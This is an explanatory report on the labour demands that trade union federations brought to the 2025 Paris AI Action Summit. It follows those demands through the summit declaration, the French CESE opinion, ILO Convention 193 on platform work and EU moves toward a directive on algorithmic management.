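# Trade union demands on AI at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

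## The summit and the union organisations involved

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Those attending included heads of state and government, company executives, researchers, campaigners and trade union federations. Among the federations was the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), the world body of national union confederations. The unions used the summit to press for the protection of workers whose employers are introducing AI to recruit, schedule and monitor staff, or to do part of their work.

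### Format and themes

The Paris summit was the third in a series. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, and both focused mainly on the safety of advanced AI. France widened the agenda to five themes, listed by the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs in *AI Action Summit* (2025): AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety now fell mostly under trust in AI. The future of work had its own summit envoy, Sana de Courcelles.

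The organisers expected almost 100 countries and over a thousand representatives of business and civil society, according to the French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. On 10 February the participants met in the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall, for a forum of talks and round tables. The heads of state and government held their plenary session there the next day. France scheduled a week of other events around these two days, including a scientific conference and a business day for start-ups and investors.

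For unions, the most relevant of these was a day-long conference at the Labour Ministry on 10 February. The programme, the French Ministry of Labour's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), included a session on algorithmic management, the use of software to recruit, schedule, monitor, evaluate or dismiss workers. In a typical case, a warehouse system sets a picking rate from scanner data and sends a warning to anyone who falls below it. The ITUC's annual Global Rights Index (2026) gave a harsher example, involving control over a worker's account. In India in September 2025, a worker lost access to her platform account after she told others that a customer had harassed her. She regained access only after agreeing to stop discussing the incident and to name the colleagues she had told. The ITUC did not report whether a person or a program blocked her.

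The French organisers talked about work mainly in terms of adapting to AI. On 5 February, Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, told the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament's lower house that the economic aim was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Bouverot added that AI would transform many occupations, so workers would need training and social dialogue (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025). Jean-Paul Lecoq, a communist deputy, told the hearing that dockers in Le Havre were worried about the automation of ports. In reply, Google France's head of public policy recommended thinking of an occupation as a changing set of tasks and skills. This was a reasonable answer about training, but it did not address who decides whether to automate the port.

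Social dialogue, Bouverot's term, is any negotiation, consultation or exchange of information between employers, unions and often government. It includes telling staff representatives about a new scheduling system a month before switching it on, as well as spending a year negotiating the terms of its use. A government can therefore promise social dialogue on AI without promising unions any say over the result. Governments can also skip it altogether. The ITUC reported that Mauritius raised its pension age from 60 to 65 in 2025 without meaningful consultation of the unions.

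### The declaration

The AI Action Summit's main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is a short declaration of six numbered paragraphs. It deals with work in two places.

The summit statement addresses work in two places. The first is a list of six priorities. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the fourth priority is "Encouraging AI deployment that positively shapes the future of work and labour markets", along with opportunity for sustainable growth. The second is in the steps for delivering on the priorities, where the signatories recognise a need for more shared knowledge about AI's effects on the job market and support a network of observatories (bodies that collect and compare evidence) to help meet it. They also want to use AI to foster productivity, skills, working conditions and social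 dialogue.

The summit statement lists social dialogue among the good things that AI might foster, whereas the unions wanted dialogue to determine how employers use AI. The terms "trade union", "worker" and "collective bargaining" do not appear anywhere in the statement. Its paragraph on governance mentions the protection of consumers and of intellectual property, but not labour rights. The same paragraph does mention human rights law, which includes the freedom to form a union, but it leaves the reader to make that connection.

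Nothing said at the summit changed these passages on work. On 7 February, three days before the opening, the Council of the European Union sent member states a draft of the *Statement* (2025) with the same wording on work. Negotiators later changed a sentence on international discussions of AI governance but left the labour passages as they were.

The declaration has no legal force. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the notice by which EU governments endorsed it, has the subject line "Approval of an NBI", the Council's shorthand for a non-binding instrument. States do not ratify such a text, and the declaration contains no deadlines and no procedure for checking compliance. An employee in a signatory country cannot rely on it against an employer. Unions can use it politically, by quoting it to ministers.

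Outside observers disagreed about the text's value. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, thought it reflected common concerns about sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and "especially, the future of work", as he commented in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. That seems generous, given that the text has two passages on work and one is mostly about gathering information. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text extremely vague and unambitious, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The criticism of vagueness is hard to dispute, at least on labour.

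### Who signed

The Canadian government's list of signatories has 58 states, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. All 27 EU members are on it, as are China, India, Japan, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. Counts vary a little between sources, possibly because signing stayed open. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the Elysée, the French president's office, said on 11 February that more countries could still join.

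Another published list of signatories has mistakes (Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing), but it shows that organisations could sign as well as states. It includes the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, but no union organisation.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Hallam (2025) reported their reasons in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, an article for the German broadcaster DW. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and objected to European rules on online content and privacy. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. In this account, neither government objected to the passages on work. The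 refusals still mattered to the unions because the United States is home to many of the companies whose products they want regulated. Its refusal to sign a text that imposed no obligations suggested that it was unlikely to accept a binding one.

### The union organisations

The union bodies differ mainly in which institution each can reach. Their membership figures can't be added together because some members are counted more than once. France's CFDT, CGT and FO, for instance, belong to both the ITUC and its European counterpart.

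The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) is the broadest of these organisations. Its members are 340 national confederations in 169 countries, which by its own count represent 191 million workers. It has close ties with the other international bodies described below, according to *International Trade Union Confederation* on the Kazakh trade union site kasipodaq.kz, and it works regularly with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour.

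The ILO is tripartite, meaning that governments, employers and unions run it jointly. At its annual conference, each country's delegation has four votes: two for the government, one for the employers and one for the workers. Unions can therefore vote on the ILO's rules, which they cannot do at an AI summit. The most powerful of these rules are conventions, which are labour treaties that bind the states that ratify them. Convention 87, for example, protects the right to form and join a union, but it does not bind the United States, which has never ratified it.

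The ITUC already invokes Convention 87 and Convention 98, its companion on the right to organise, against AI. In the 2026 index it described software that flags workers who discuss union matters and software that suppresses union posts by labelling them as spam. It argued that such surveillance deters people from organising. The index is based on reports from the ITUC's affiliates, so it gives the unions' side of each case.

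UNI Global Union organises by industry, bringing together service-sector unions that represent more than 20 million workers in 150 countries, according to its *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025). Their members include call centre staff, bank tellers, cashiers, warehouse workers, IT specialists and screenwriters, many of whom do the kinds of work that AI firms hope to automate. UNI has signed over 50 global agreements and protocols directly with employers, covering more than 14 million workers, according to a UNI leaflet. Its 2022 agreement with Teleperformance, a call centre company, covers 410,000 people in over 90 countries.

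These agreements secure basic rights, such as the right to organise, which make collective bargaining possible at a particular company or site. In collective bargaining, unions and employers negotiate an agreement on pay or conditions. For example, a call centre's union might accept software that scores recorded calls, on the written condition that managers use the scores for training and never for dismissal. Unlike a consultation, this gives the union something it can enforce. However, employers can sometimes leave a collective agreement. The ITUC's index records that Adidas did so in Germany by downgrading its membership of the industry's employers' association. The ITUC found restrictions on the right to bargain in 121 of the 151 countries it assessed in 2026.

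The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) is the unions' official channel to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that issues economic research and policy standards. It has 59 affiliated unions from 32 OECD countries, representing close to 60 million workers, according to TUAC's *Members*. TUAC (2025) says in a leaflet that it takes part in OECD meetings, from policy committees up to ministerial level, and tries to influence the outcomes of the G7 and G20. Its role is advisory, without the vote that unions have at the ILO.

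The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents 45 million workers in Europe, according to Davies's Euronews report, *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit*. It directs its demands mainly at the European Union, whose treaties require the European Commission to consult unions and employers before proposing social legislation. Such legislation usually takes the form of a directive, which member states must write into their national law. The Working Time Directive, for example, limits the average working week to 48 hours. In March 2025 the ETUC's executive committee adopted a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, on the premise that AI is neither good nor bad for workers in itself and that its effects depend on who controls it and how they use it.

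France has several national confederations, which compete for members. Five of them were on the Labour Ministry's programme:

- the CFDT (French Democratic Confederation of Labour) and the CGT (General Confederation of Labour), the two largest, which recruit across all occupations;
- FO (Force Ouvrière), which broke away from the CGT in the 1940s;
- the CFE-CGC, which represents managers, engineers and other professional staff;
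- the CFTC, the Christian workers' confederation.

French law recognises these five as representative at national level, which allows them to negotiate agreements for most of the private sector with the employers' organisations MEDEF (the largest), CPME (small and medium-sized firms) and U2P (local businesses). French governments also consult the five on labour law. The five do not always act together, and in 2020 the CGT refused to sign a national agreement on telework that the other four signed. Two smaller bodies, UNSA and Solidaires, lack this national status. Solidaires' union for IT workers took part in a "counter-summit" less than a kilometre from the Grand Palais, at which union representatives warned that chatbots were destroying jobs (VOA, 2025).

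### Three demands

The federations brought separate lists to Paris, but three demands run through them.

One union demand was a say in decisions about AI. In an open letter to Macron, the ETUC asked governments for better union representation at future AI summits and other intergovernmental meetings on AI. The ITUC wanted unions to be involved in deciding how employers introduce AI.

The unions also wanted binding law. The ETUC's letter called for regulation of AI in the workplace. In a statement published by the New Zealand news site Scoop as *AI Action Summit*, the ITUC insisted on human oversight of decisions about jobs and wages and asked for an ILO convention on platform work, which people find through delivery or ride apps.

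The remaining demand was to bargain over AI at work. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, made it the focus of her speech to the summit. More than 70 employers signed a voluntary pledge that includes commitments to bargaining and union consultation, according to UNI's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025).

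## A seat in the decisions: who was consulted and who spoke

Around the Paris summit, union representatives had a fair number of chances to speak and some chances to give their views beforehand, but there is no sign that they shared any decision. A union leader who speaks at a summit gets publicity, but other people write the text. A government that consults unions asks for their views before it settles the programme or the text, and it remains free to ignore them. Unions share a decision only when they have a vote or a veto, as they do at the ILO's annual conference.

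### The preparation

In a written contribution requested before the summit opened, the CGT complained that nobody had formally asked it to help build the summit, in particular the part on the future of work. It said the same was true of the other French unions, the ETUC, the ITUC and Eurocadres, which represents professional and managerial staff at European level. The CGT named one exception, a committee known by its French initials, CDSEI.

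The French government set up the Committee for Social Dialogue on European and International Issues (CDSEI) in 1998 to inform and consult unions and employers about labour policy in the EU and other international organisations. It began with eight members from unions and eight from employers' organisations, according to Eurofound's *Committee created for social dialogue on European and international issues* (1998). The CGT, CFDT and FO had two seats each, and the CFTC and CFE-CGC had one each. At an initial meeting that December, the MEDEF representative regretted that there was no agenda and that each delegation had very little time to speak.

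The committee's members give opinions, but the government makes the decisions. In a written answer of January 2016, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 83493*, the French government described the committee as consultative and informal. It met nine times in 2014, mostly on EU business such as preparing for meetings of employment ministers, and the French labour minister chaired one meeting. The government also called it the only official forum for dialogue on European questions and, to a lesser extent, international ones, so an official could reasonably have treated it as the proper place to discuss the summit with French unions.

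Three international bodies, the ETUC, ITUC and Eurocadres, had no seats among the original sixteen, and neither did UNSA or Solidaires. The CGT's complaint is therefore stronger for the international bodies than for itself, since it had a seat on the committee and was asked to write.

The organisers do not seem to have answered the complaint in public, but the declaration's opening paragraph may show how they saw the unions' place. The French text, CNW's *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists those who came to Paris as heads of state and government, international organisations, and representatives of civil society, the private sector, universities and research. Unions presumably count as civil society, together with charities and campaign groups. They are an odd fit in that category because they can negotiate agreements that bind an employer, which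 campaign groups usually can't.

The CGT wanted the ILO to deal with AI at work, and it opposed giving the subject to a new international body that large technology companies would dominate. It said that unions carry the same weight in the ILO as governments and employers. This overstates their weight, since workers have only a quarter of the votes there, but even that would have given unions a far greater say than they had in Paris.

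### The CESE opinion

Unions had more influence over the opinion on AI that France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) adopted on 14 January 2025, four weeks before the summit. The CESE is an advisory assembly whose members come from unions, employers' organisations, associations and other groups. CESE's *La contribution de la société civile au Sommet* (2025) presents the opinion as civil society's contribution to the summit.

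Two of the three people who led work on the opinion were trade unionists. Thierry Cadart of the CFDT chaired the temporary commission that prepared it. One of the commission's two rapporteurs, Erik Meyer, is a federal secretary of the rail union SUD-Rail. The other, Marianne Tordeux Bitker, is director of public affairs at France Digitale, which represents start-ups. The commission met every Thursday from September 2024 and included ten citizens chosen by lot, according to a bulletin from Meyer's group in the assembly, Groupe ASE.

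The opinion *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l'intérêt général* (Meyer and Tordeux Bitker, 2025) makes 32 recommendations. One is that employers should be cautious before they adopt an AI system. They should study its likely effects, involve employees or their representatives, and use the results as a basis for discussion with staff bodies. Another is that unions and employers should negotiate a national agreement on AI.

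If a warehouse wanted new software to set the pace of picking, managers following the recommendation would study its effect on workload and discuss it with staff representatives before introducing it. The representatives could object to the software but couldn't stop it. In its contribution to the summit, the CGT asked for union representatives to have a veto over the employer's AI strategy and the settings of the tools.

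The CESE's opinion records 102 votes for, 10 against and 22 abstentions. The CESE's web page gives 99 for, but the opinion's roll call lists 102 names in favour, so the higher number is probably right. The six union confederations with their own groups cast 36 of the 134 votes. Of these, 26 were in favour and 10, all from the CGT, were abstentions.

FO's five members voted for the opinion. In CESE's *Déclaration du groupe CGT-FO* (2025), they welcomed the opinion's treatment of AI as a human product that reflects political choices and interests. They wanted public authorities to regulate AI and ensure it was transparent. They also called for massive investment in European research, infrastructure and software, and for AI to bring progress for workers, not just productivity gains for employers.

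In CESE's *Déclaration du groupe CGT* (2025), the CGT's members said that their abstention was in no way neutral. They acknowledged that the opinion had taken up the philosophy of their proposals, but they saw no real will to put it into practice in companies. They cited the French tax administration, which they said had introduced AI without social dialogue and worsened working conditions. They added that members of the commission had called for a moratorium. Their sharpest criticism was that the opinion had been drafted mainly to lend the summit the CESE's "caution citoyenne", roughly a citizens' seal of approval. They feared that the summit would lead to a world AI organisation when governments should be strengthening the ILO.

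The charge about the seal of approval has some merit. The CESE wanted to deliver its opinion before the summit, as Groupe ASE openly says, and the deadline hurt the work. The student and youth group abstained because it lacked the time to build up expertise and hold all the necessary debates. The environmental group, which cast all ten votes against, also complained about the timetable, and even Meyer's own group thought the time too short. But the rush doesn't necessarily mean that somebody softened the text to please the organisers. Meyer's simpler explanation was that the commission agreed on the need to control AI's development but disagreed about how.

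The employers' votes fit this explanation. The business group cast 19 votes in favour while arguing that Europe should invest more and regulate less. Since FO also supported the opinion, it must have left many questions unsettled. FO and the CGT seem to have disagreed more about whether such a text was worth having than about AI itself.

The other four confederations also voted in favour, and Meyer and Tordeux Bitker include their statements:

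- The CFDT, with twelve votes, found the opinion balanced. It thought that the debate concentrated too much on the number of jobs and wanted unions and employers to discuss how AI changes the work itself. Social dialogue and democratic debate should settle which uses are desirable and which to limit or ban.
- UNSA, with four votes, wanted workers to take part in innovation from the start, since they know how the job is really done. It regretted that the CESE had scattered the results of an earlier study of AI and work across several recommendations.
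- The CFTC, with three votes, opposed adopting AI merely to stay in the industrial race. It supported involving unions and employers when companies introduce AI systems.
- The CFE-CGC, with two votes, made the most practical case. Employees resist a technology that managers impose on them, and the employer may then lose some of the gains it expected.

All four statements call for some form of involvement, but none calls for a veto. An employer could provide that involvement through a serious negotiation or a single meeting.

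The CESE could only advise the summit. The declaration contains nothing about employers studying an AI system's effects with staff before adopting it.

### On the summit's stages

Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union made the most prominent union appearance that the federations publicised. On 10 February she joined a panel called "Harnessing AI for the Future of Work" with Guillaume Faury, chief executive of Airbus; Denis Machuel, chief executive of the staffing company Adecco; and Gilbert Houngbo, director-general of the ILO. The summit's work envoy, Sana de Courcelles, moderated.

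Hoffman argued that workers' fear of AI was reasonable because they did not trust employers to include them in decisions about where and how to use it, and they doubted that their jobs were safe or that they would have a chance to learn new skills. She said that having a say at work reduces the fear and the risks, and that unions have long experience of negotiating over new technology. She also said that, even by modest projections, AI would displace many millions of people within five years, but the remarks UNI published do not identify the projections. She described the choice as one between letting AI widen the gap between rich and poor and giving workers a seat at the table.

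UNI Global Union, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called Hoffman one of the few participants speaking directly on behalf of workers. The makeup of the panel supports the claim. Two of the four speakers ran large companies, and Houngbo heads an organisation that answers to governments and employers as well as unions.

Eric Manzi, the ITUC's deputy general secretary, also used the summit to stress the need to protect and involve workers, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Trade union rights are key to technological transformation, ITUC insists*. African Tech Workers Rising, a project that UNI supports, was a featured presenter. It brought Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator, who represented people in Africa and elsewhere doing the human work behind digital products. Subcontractors often employ these workers, while a large technology company sets the terms of the contract.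 A say in their direct employer's decisions would do little for them if the important decisions are made in California. They are organising for better pay and safer jobs, and they want the technology companies to answer for conditions at the subcontractors.

Unions also had openings through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups. According to the EESC, its president, Oliver Röpke, a former leader of its Workers' Group, told a round table on AI in the workplace on the morning of 10 February that workers must have a say in how AI enters their jobs. Later that day, the EESC and the CESE held a side event on AI at work, which the French labour minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, attended.

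The EESC also took part in a summit workshop with union leaders, chief executives and government representatives. Franca Salis-Madinier, a national secretary of CFDT Cadres, the CFDT's organisation for managers, moderated it. At the side event, she presented an EESC opinion she had drafted, which called for stronger involvement of workers when employers introduce AI. According to the EESC, Isabel Yglesias Julià of the Employers' Group put forward a counter-opinion arguing that existing EU law was adequate. The unions therefore debated with employers in Paris, with a minister at the event, but they debated the EESC's opinions rather than the declaration.

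### Outside the summit

Other trade unionists attended the counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde. Speakers there talked less about representation and more about particular workplaces, according to VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025).

Sandrine Larizza, from the CGT at the public employment service France Travail, said that generative AI was now answering unemployed people's emails in place of staff. She said AI made employees work faster but meet fewer of the public's needs, and broke their jobs into tiny tasks. France Travail had announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral a few days earlier.

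Marie Vairon, general secretary of the postal union Sud PTT, said that the post office was testing about 40 AI projects with its workers. Management had tested a tool for scheduling and simplifying tasks since 2020 and introduced it more generally in 2023, but she called the results "not conclusive". The post office's bank already used a conversational robot, Lucy, for about 300,000 calls a month, and Vairon worried about plans for AI to coach its advisers. These are the speakers' own descriptions, without the employers' side, but they show why unions wanted a say. By 2025 the post office had already adopted the scheduling tool, so a union there could only discuss whether to keep it.

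The summit's organisers had not shut out every union at the counter-summit. The CGT had a speaker there and also a place on the Labour Ministry's programme. UNSA, which had voted for the CESE opinion, sent education specialists to the counter-summit, one of whom pointed out that students were using AI whether teachers liked it or not. During the summit, the CGT's *Appel à une régulation démocratique de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) called for democratic regulation so that AI would serve the general interest and not only large technology companies.

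FO held its first AI day in the same week. About a hundred members attended, along with researchers and other experts. In the editorial *Face à l'intelligence artificielle, faisons preuve d'intelligence collective !* (2025), general secretary Frédéric Souillot wrote that the time for being for or against AI had passed and that the union should fight deregulated AI. The theme of the day was drawing up a list of demands to pursue through collective bargaining, social dialogue and regulation. FO had already worked on AI at European and international level, but it was apparently still compiling this list while heads of government were in Paris, so better access would have been of limited use to it.

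### Later summits

Euronews (2025) reported that the ETUC asked for better representation at later summits. This was a weaker request than asking for a vote, because a government could meet it by inviting more union speakers.

The first test was the India AI Impact Summit, which opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. Speakers on the opening day argued that AI could improve job matching and training and need not replace workers, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Kicks Off* (2026). *Labour Market Resilience in Focus* (2026), from the Indian government agency NeGD, describes a session the next day on early signs that AI was putting pressure on the employment of younger workers in exposed occupations.

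Union access is harder to find at the India summit. Digital Watch's *AI adoption and jobs debated at India summit* describes the participants as governments, companies and international organisations, and reports that 91 countries endorsed the declaration. That brief description doesn't rule out union speakers, but little suggests that India gave unions a larger role than France had. IndustriALL's *Indian unions unite around organizing and Just Transition* (2026) reports that Indian unions met in New Delhi a month later and discussed the systematic exclusion of workers from decision-making. That discussion was about industry in general, not the summit.

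Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are the opportunities of AI and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Work is not a separate priority, although it could come under either.

Preparations for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva began early enough for unions to take part. On 1 April 2026, ICT4Peace, a foundation concerned with technology and peace, held a workshop in Zurich at the Swiss government's invitation. About 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society attended, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Attendance was by invitation, but the organisers also ran an open call for written submissions and sent the Swiss government a report on the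 workshop and the submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). Any union could therefore send in its views on the same terms as anyone else.

ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) advises that inclusivity "must be designed as a process, not treated as an event feature". This advice is promising for the ETUC. In practice it would mean working groups in several languages before the summit, and some respondents proposed preparatory events for different regions and sectors. An event on work, with unions helping to set its agenda, would partly provide what the CGT said was missing before Paris.

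In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries at a UN meeting in Geneva, called for AI governance to be truly multi-stakeholder, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was talking about AI governance in general and made no promise to unions about the summit. A multi-stakeholder meeting can include unions without giving them a vote.

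## Binding law: an ILO convention, a European directive and OECD standards

The summit could not pass laws, so the unions wanted the governments in Paris to commit to making them elsewhere, mainly at the ILO and in the European Union. States can decline to ratify an ILO convention, but EU member states must implement a directive. The OECD mostly issues standards that governments and companies promise to follow but that no court enforces.

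### A convention on platform work

Besides union involvement and human oversight, the ITUC's summit statement demanded that nobody use AI to undermine fundamental rights such as the right to organise. The only legal instrument it named was the ILO convention on platform work.

This was a fairly safe request, because the ITUC was seeking support for talks that would have happened anyway. The ILO's Governing Body had announced in 2023 that it would consider such a convention, according to *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, by the employment law firm Littler, and negotiations were due to start four months after the summit. Platform work was still a sensible place to start, because the software behind a delivery app already does much of a manager's job. It offers couriers work, sets the price and can lock them out.

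In its written contribution to the summit, the CGT argued that the talks on a platform convention would not cover every aspect of AI at work. It wanted a separate ILO convention for all workers who help to produce AI or are exposed to it, including content moderators and office workers whose employers buy chatbots. It asked the states in Paris to commit to starting work on this convention. It also said in advance that observatories, company "commitments" and non-binding charters would not be enough, but most of what the summit went on to produce for workers took these forms.

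The difficulty with the CGT's proposal is its breadth. Almost all workers may soon be exposed to AI, and rules that suit both a radiologist and a lorry driver are likely to be very general.

The ILO's annual conference adopted the platform convention, Convention 193, on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). Littler counts 38 abstentions and reports that the United States voted against the convention.

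The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers self-employed and informal workers as well as employees. It has three articles on automated systems:

- Before a worker starts, the platform must tell the worker and the worker's representatives which automated systems monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions about it, and how far they affect working conditions and access to work.
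- States must ensure that platforms use these systems responsibly, in line with fundamental rights at work.
- A worker can ask for a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. They can also ask for a review if the decision withholds money, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in this.

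Under these rules, the Indian platform worker who lost access to her account after telling colleagues about a customer's harassment could demand an explanation and a review, but only if a program had made the decision. If a manager had blocked her, she would have to rely on another article, which bans suspensions on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. In either case, India would first have to ratify the convention.

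Some of the wording is loose. Platforms must provide a review "as appropriate". After consulting unions and employers, a state can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if it faces "special problems of a substantial nature". States must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a company could cite this duty when a courier asks how its rating system works. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a first scholarly reading, acknowledges significant compromises in the text but stresses that it fully recognises platform work as work.

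The convention does more to meet the ITUC's demand for human oversight than any of its other demands. It does less for union involvement, because the first article only requires a platform to inform workers' representatives about a system, not to negotiate with them.

The convention comes into force twelve months after two states ratify it, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027. It is unclear whether any state had ratified it by late 2026. The United States, where many of the largest platforms are based, voted against the convention, so it is very unlikely to ratify it for now.

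The convention never mentions artificial intelligence, but according to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*, its rules apply to automated systems that incorporate AI. Its larger limit, which the CGT predicted, is that it covers only platform work. Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* raises the question of human review outside platform work. Under the convention, a courier whose app deactivates her account could ask for a review, but a warehouse employee whose manager dismisses him because of a rating from similar software could not.

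Unions hope to use it as a precedent, and IndustriALL Global Union's *How unions are shaping the future of work* (2026) argues that it sets one for regulating algorithmic management wherever AI governs work. The paper also cites ILO conclusions on AI in manufacturing, under which AI must serve decent work, productivity growth and a just transition. These conclusions are guidance that states do not ratify. The ILO does not appear to have scheduled negotiations on the general AI convention that the CGT wanted.

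### A European directive

In Europe, the unions asked for a law covering every workplace. The ETUC sent its open letter to Macron on 10 February 2025, as the summit opened. It asked for regulation of AI at work and seats at later summits. It also wanted governments to enforce competition law robustly, with measures to break up Big Tech. According to Davies, the ETUC argued that any benefit to workers "will be annulled if AI is monopolised by a handful of tech companies", and that these companies' focus on their own power and profit is incompatible with European values.

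The link between monopoly and working conditions is weaker than the letter implies. Splitting up a software supplier would give warehouse workers no new rights against their employer, though it might give employers and unions more products to choose from and leave large technology companies with less influence in Brussels.

The ETUC's resolution of March 2025 was more exact. It repeated a call from 2022 for a directive on algorithmic systems at work, using the EU's Platform Work Directive as a foundation. That directive already gives platform workers information about automated systems and human review of significant decisions. The ETUC wanted a minimum standard for all workers:

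- people oversee every decision-making process that AI drives, which the ETUC calls the "human-in-control" principle;
- workers can contest automated decisions and demand that a person intervene;
- employers must involve unions in workplace decisions about AI and allow for negotiated solutions;
- monitoring is transparent and non-intrusive, and AI does not process psychological data or personal data unrelated to work.

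In one sentence, the resolution goes further and claims a right for workers and their representatives to "challenge and overturn" AI decisions. Read literally, this would let a shop assistant cancel a rota made by software. The rest of the passage suggests a weaker right, under which she could object and a manager would have to review the rota.

In the resolution, the ETUC also condemned the Commission's announcement that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal that would have eased the burden of proof on people suing over damage from AI. Unions had just asked for binding law in Paris, and the ETUC dated the announcement to 12 February 2025, the day after the summit closed. The withdrawal was part of the Commission's annual work programme, which was almost certainly under way before the summit ended, so the summit probably did not cause it.

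The ETUC described the withdrawn directive as a way to hold employers to account, which was generous, since the proposal dealt with civil claims in general. But it was reasonable to worry that if nobody settles who is liable, the blame may fall on the worker operating the machine. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the example of a forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognise a person. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, so the driver may struggle to prove that he was not at fault.

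The main French confederations backed a directive too. The CGT called for one on the summit's closing day, along with an ILO convention. The CFDT's *Numérique et intelligence artificielle* (2026), a paper for its congress in Bordeaux, supports a directive on algorithmic systems at work, as does the ETUC. The CFDT's previous congress, in 2022, had already demanded that a person make any decision that affects workers. FO wants a French law as well as a European one.

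### Parliament's request and the Quality Jobs Act

Only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation, but the European Parliament can ask it to. Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right EPP group, drafted such a request. The employment committee broadly supported it in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. At that stage the draft explicitly asked for a directive. In October the ETUC's deputy general secretary, Isabelle Schömann, wrote to members of the Parliament in support, arguing that a dedicated directive would create a level playing field for companies.

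Parliament adopted *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) on 17 December 2025, by a large majority, according to an ETUC reaction published by industriAll Europe. By then the request was somewhat weaker, because it called for EU action without specifying the legal form.

In its reply of 10 March 2026, the Commission restated a general commitment to answer such requests with a legislative act, but made this depend on its consultation of unions and employers. It wanted to concentrate on enforcing and clarifying existing law, adding "targeted complementary measures" only where necessary. A parliamentary source quoted by Agence Europe (2026) called the reply "real doublespeak", which is harsh, although the reply did leave the Commission free to propose almost anything.

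A European directive would probably come through the Quality Jobs Act, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in September 2025. Twelve trade unions and 22 employers' organisations responded to a first consultation, and the Commission opened a second in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management and AI first among five priorities, ahead of safety and health, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. In its reply to the first consultation, the ETUC had demanded binding legislation on similar topics and on telework. It wants the package to include a dedicated AI directive.

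AI is only one of the issues that unions want this act to address. On 1 December 2026, according to the building workers' federation EFBWW, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters to demand a fair Quality Jobs Act. Their main demands were limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and stronger inspections. The Commission had still not published its proposal. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that Roxana Mînzatu, a Commission executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt one in early December.

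A proposal would only begin the process. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. At the same pace, a directive proposed now would reach most workplaces at the end of 2031.

Meanwhile, the EU has loosened its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that employers use to manage staff. In May 2026 a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus took machinery and its AI safety components, such as the forklift's braking system, out of the directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery law, according to Ståhl and Romani.

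### OECD standards

TUAC tries to influence OECD standards by commenting on them while officials draft them. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but member governments agree to them, and unions can publicly criticise governments that don't follow them. The OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises have a little more force, because governments that adhere to them must run contact points where unions can file complaints against companies, although the contact points cannot fine those companies.

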